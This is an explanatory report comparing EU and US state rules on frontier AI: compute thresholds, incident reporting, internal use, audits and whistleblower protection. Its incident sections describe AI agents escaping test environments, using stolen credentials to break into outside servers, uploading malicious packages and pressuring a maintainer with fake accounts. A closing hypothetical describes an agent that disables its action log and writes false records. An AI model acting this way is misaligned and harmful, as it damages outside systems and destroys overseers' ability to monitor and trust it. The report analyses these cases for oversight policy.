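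The act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public or a private body runs them. It also largely leaves out internal deployment. Its preamble exempts a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, provided these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, test models, and require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. Models on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and the largest Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

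### California's SB 53

*SB 53* has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training one (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" with further duties.

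Every frontier developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The basic version contains little about safety and, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), covers matters such as the release date, the intended uses and any conditions of use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe what outside evaluators did. Catastrophic risk here means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

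Large developers must also publish a framework for managing such risks and follow it, or pay up to $1 million per violation. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for "loss of control", as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, but an outside group could check OpenAI's conduct against its promises because the law had made the company publish them. However, companies write their own frameworks, so a company that broke a promise could make a vaguer one next time.

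Developers must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
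- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports are confidential, but the office must publish anonymised annual summaries, starting by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*.

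SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models. Its definition of a release is making a model available for others to use, change or copy, which clearly covers publishing the weights. Unlike the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, it doesn't require developers to be able to shut their models down, so they can publish weights and still comply fully. The law excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

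### New York and Illinois

New York first passed a stricter version of its RAISE Act, then amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act identifies large developers by revenue instead of compute (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). It exempts academic research and has no rules on audits or whistleblowers, but it requires incident reports within 72 hours (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). A report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law.

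Illinois also gives developers 72 hours to report, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. They must report to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. A large developer must be audited every year from 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditors are entitled to the materials they need but must follow the company's security rules (DLA Piper, 2026). They check whether the developer is following its own framework, so they can find breaches of the framework more easily than weaknesses in it.

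There may also be too few qualified auditors at first. California passed laws in 2026 to certify them, but its registry doesn't have to be fully running until 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*.

| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
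| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Further duties for | No revenue test | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk |
| Internal use | Mostly outside the rules | In frameworks and regular summaries to the state | Named in incident reports | In frameworks |
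| Published weights | Lighter duties below the threshold only | Same duties as closed models | Same duties, except for academic research | Same duties as closed models |

The three states can't regulate a federal agency's own use of a model unless Congress consents. They can regulate the company that supplied the model, but only for what the company knows and may lawfully disclose.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶ operations

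On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the state laws cover less than lawmakers probably expected. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes post-training. Outsiders had guessed much higher. Four days earlier David Sacks had put leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

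A Claude model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model under any of the three state laws. Anthropic can release it without the report required for frontier models, and an incident involving it doesn't count as a critical safety incident. California encourages developers to report such incidents but doesn't require it. Anthropic publishes long safety reports with its models, but it could legally stop doing so for models below the threshold.

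The revenue tests don't fill this gap, because the states use them only to select the largest of the companies that have already passed the compute test. A company with $50 billion in revenue would have no duties under these laws if each of its models stayed below the compute threshold. Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold at least once, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion guesses that the Mythos and Fable models did. Even if it has, its main duties apply only to its frontier models.

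The EU's lower threshold covers more of these models but misses some strong open-weight ones. A common estimate of pretraining compute is six operations for each active weight and token. DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion weights for each of 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Yet DeepSeek built R1 on V3 with little further computation, and R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1. The same method gives about 3 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2. The Commission could still place such a model under the stricter rules because of its abilities, but somebody would have to notice the model and argue that it belongs there.

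Better training methods will make this problem worse. Moonshot reports a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency for Kimi K3. After three gains of that size, a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁶ operations with about 6.4 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU threshold as well.

#### Possible repairs

Anthropic has recommended since June that lawmakers lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Sacks objects that the lower threshold would burden small developers and so help the richest laboratories.

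He is right that 10²⁵ operations are within a small company's reach. An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a training run of that size would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million at $2 an hour. But a revenue test is designed to exclude such companies. A law with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and a minimum revenue of $500 million would cover the leading laboratories' smaller models but exempt most start-ups, including any that published a dangerous model before it had much income.

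In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He published OpenAI's record of it and suggested that laboratories agree on limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. It therefore misses gains like R1-Zero's in mathematics, which came entirely from reinforcement learning.

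A law could instead cover every model made by a company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research. The company would then have to report on its small and internal models, and it would still be covered if it found a more efficient training method. This looks like the best rule for the large closed companies. Regulators would still need a power like the Commission's to designate models based on their capabilities, so that they could cover small developers that publish the weights of strong models.

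From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, but only a new law can change them. On 18 November, Newsom's office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

### Models in use only inside the company

Kaplan's charts also included three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. The November model was markedly more capable than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). None of the four laws required Anthropic to tell the public about these models, and it did so partly in reply to Pachocki.

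A company can give an internal model more freedom than it would give a customer's, for example by letting it change the company's own software or help train its successor. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, so the exact number is uncertain, but such a large increase is hard to dismiss.

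Of the four laws, California's deals with internal use most directly. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. But it doesn't have to publish a report until it releases the model, and the summaries are confidential. Illinois also requires frameworks to cover internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. From 2028, auditors there will be able to check whether companies do what they promised.

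These duties also apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If Anthropic trained its three unreleased models with fewer, it could use them internally for years without telling California anything about them.

### What came to light about the 2026 break-ins

In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

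Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, describes how Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error gave the models internet access. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly dismissed evidence that the systems were real, and found no attempt by the models to hide what they did.

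In August, Meta confirmed a similar break-in, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies, according to The Indian Express.

In July, during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and cyber safeguards off. It published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* in October and reported that no harm had resulted. It had also replayed the scenario and found that Mythos 5 attacked just as often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Other testers would have found that result useful as soon as the institute had it.

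#### Whether anyone had to report them

The companies appear to have made these public disclosures voluntarily. California told reporters that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). According to IT之家, McCandlish blames the law's limit of 10²⁶ operations. If OpenAI's models were below that limit, SB 53 didn't apply to the incident. Even with a lower limit, OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in, because it injured nobody and apparently caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The only remaining ground for requiring a report would have been that a model deceived its developer, and agents can break out of a testing environment without deceiving anyone.

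European law may have required some reports to the AI Office, particularly from companies that signed the code and had to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. The office has not publicly disclosed any. None of the four laws covers the UK institute's test, because the institute was testing another organisation's model.

The legal duty therefore explains little of what the public learned, and other pressures probably mattered more. The companies and projects that the models attacked could have gone public themselves, and after OpenAI's disclosure, a rival caught hiding something similar would have been embarrassed. Those pressures are weaker if a model damages only its developer's own systems, because outsiders may never find out.

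In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, also urges the state to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). The simplest change would be to require a report whenever a model enters a computer system without permission or escapes its developer's containment, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Companies would file more reports, some of them trivial, but regulators would learn of a dangerous tendency before it killed someone.

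### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluators can learn about incidents that no law requires a company to report, but they depend on what the company's staff tell them. On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three employees, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct. Eight days later, after the three had responded publicly, OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

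The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but he said that talking to METR was his job. According to the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three also feared that the company's messages about the case had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

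Both sides could be partly right. An employee may share confidential material with an evaluator because he thinks safety requires it, even though company rules forbid it. The public has seen neither the messages nor the full rules, and OpenAI hasn't explained what information the three mishandled. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the case could make other employees more cautious with METR, because they can't tell from the company's statements what the rules prohibited.

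California's law would give little protection to someone in this position. It protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague who can investigate, but it does not cover reports to METR. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed who is protected. According to Wilson Sonsini, a covered employee can sue over retaliation and recover legal fees.

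An evaluator with a legal right to information would make such disputes less likely. An engineer who gave an Illinois auditor a necessary document in 2028 would be helping the company obey the law. Anthropic plans to go further by placing evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, giving them about the same access as its own risk teams, and letting them report incidents. But the plan is voluntary, and Anthropic could presumably end it if the evaluators became inconvenient. A good agreement would state in advance what employees may tell the evaluators and what the evaluators may publish.

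### One fault on three routes

Suppose that at noon on Monday 7 December 2026, somebody discovers that an AI agent has been switching off the program that records its actions, finishing its task, and then writing a false record. Tests show that it does this in about one in 20 tasks. Nobody has been hurt. The model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and its developer is a large company in California.

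#### An unreleased company model

The company's engineers find the fault while using the model for their own work. Because the agent deceived its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception, the company must decide whether the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If it does, the company must tell the Office of Emergency Services by 22 December. If the company decides otherwise, it can wait and report the behaviour in its next regular summary of internal risks, provided that its assessments cover it. In either case, the company doesn't have to tell the public before it releases the model, and it may not have to do so at release either.

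If the engineers had found the same fault on 7 January, the company would have had to report it to New York and Illinois by noon on 10 January, again only if it judged the fault a critical incident. The EU would probably have learned of it when the company prepared to sell the model there. The company could have told the federal government, but Executive Order 14409 doesn't require it to.

SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services the right to test the model. The attorney general could investigate a suspected violation, and METR could examine the model if the company invited it. The company can withdraw the model completely by stopping it on its own servers the same afternoon, though none of the four laws requires this. No state could have required a report if training had taken 8 × 10²⁵ operations.

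#### Published weights

Suppose the company published the weights in October, and a university researcher discovers the fault on her own machine. She has no duty to tell anyone, though California and New York let members of the public report incidents. If she tells the company, it may still not have to report the fault to California, because the agent deceived her rather than the company. The company would have to report if the fault led to a death or injury through loss of control, or if a catastrophic risk materialised.

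The model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so in the EU its developer gets no open-source exemption. The developer must keep assessing the risks and must tell the AI Office without undue delay if the fault contributes to a serious incident. A Chinese model with V3's compute would be below every threshold, and only a Commission decision could bring it under the stricter rules.

Anyone may inspect the weights, so other researchers could confirm the fault within days. The developer can publish a corrected version, and the Commission could require the developer to recall the old one. Hosting sites would probably comply, but people who had already downloaded the file would still have it, and the developer has no list of who they are, so it could not warn them directly.

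#### A copy on a classified network

In the last case, an agency runs a copy it has fine-tuned on secret documents, and an analyst finds the fault. The EU act excludes this use, and the state laws don't bind the agency. The analyst must follow the agency's own rules, which may be secret too. If the system supports intelligence work and the fault is a significant failure, the agency must inform the congressional intelligence committees. The law sets no specific deadline, and the agency judges what is significant.

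Only people with clearance, such as the agency's testers, its inspector general and congressional investigators, can inspect the model, and they may first have to hear about the fault from the agency. The agency can stop using the model at once. The supplier can't switch it off, and under NSPM-11 it needs the government's approval to significantly change a system the military depends on.

If an agency finds a fault in a model during classified work, the supplier may not know about it. If one of the supplier's cleared engineers was present, SB 53 might in principle require the company to report the fault, but the engineer can't pass classified information to a California office or to uncleared colleagues, who may be selling almost the same model to hospitals and banks. Unless the agency agrees to release the finding, the public version will keep the fault until someone discovers it again.
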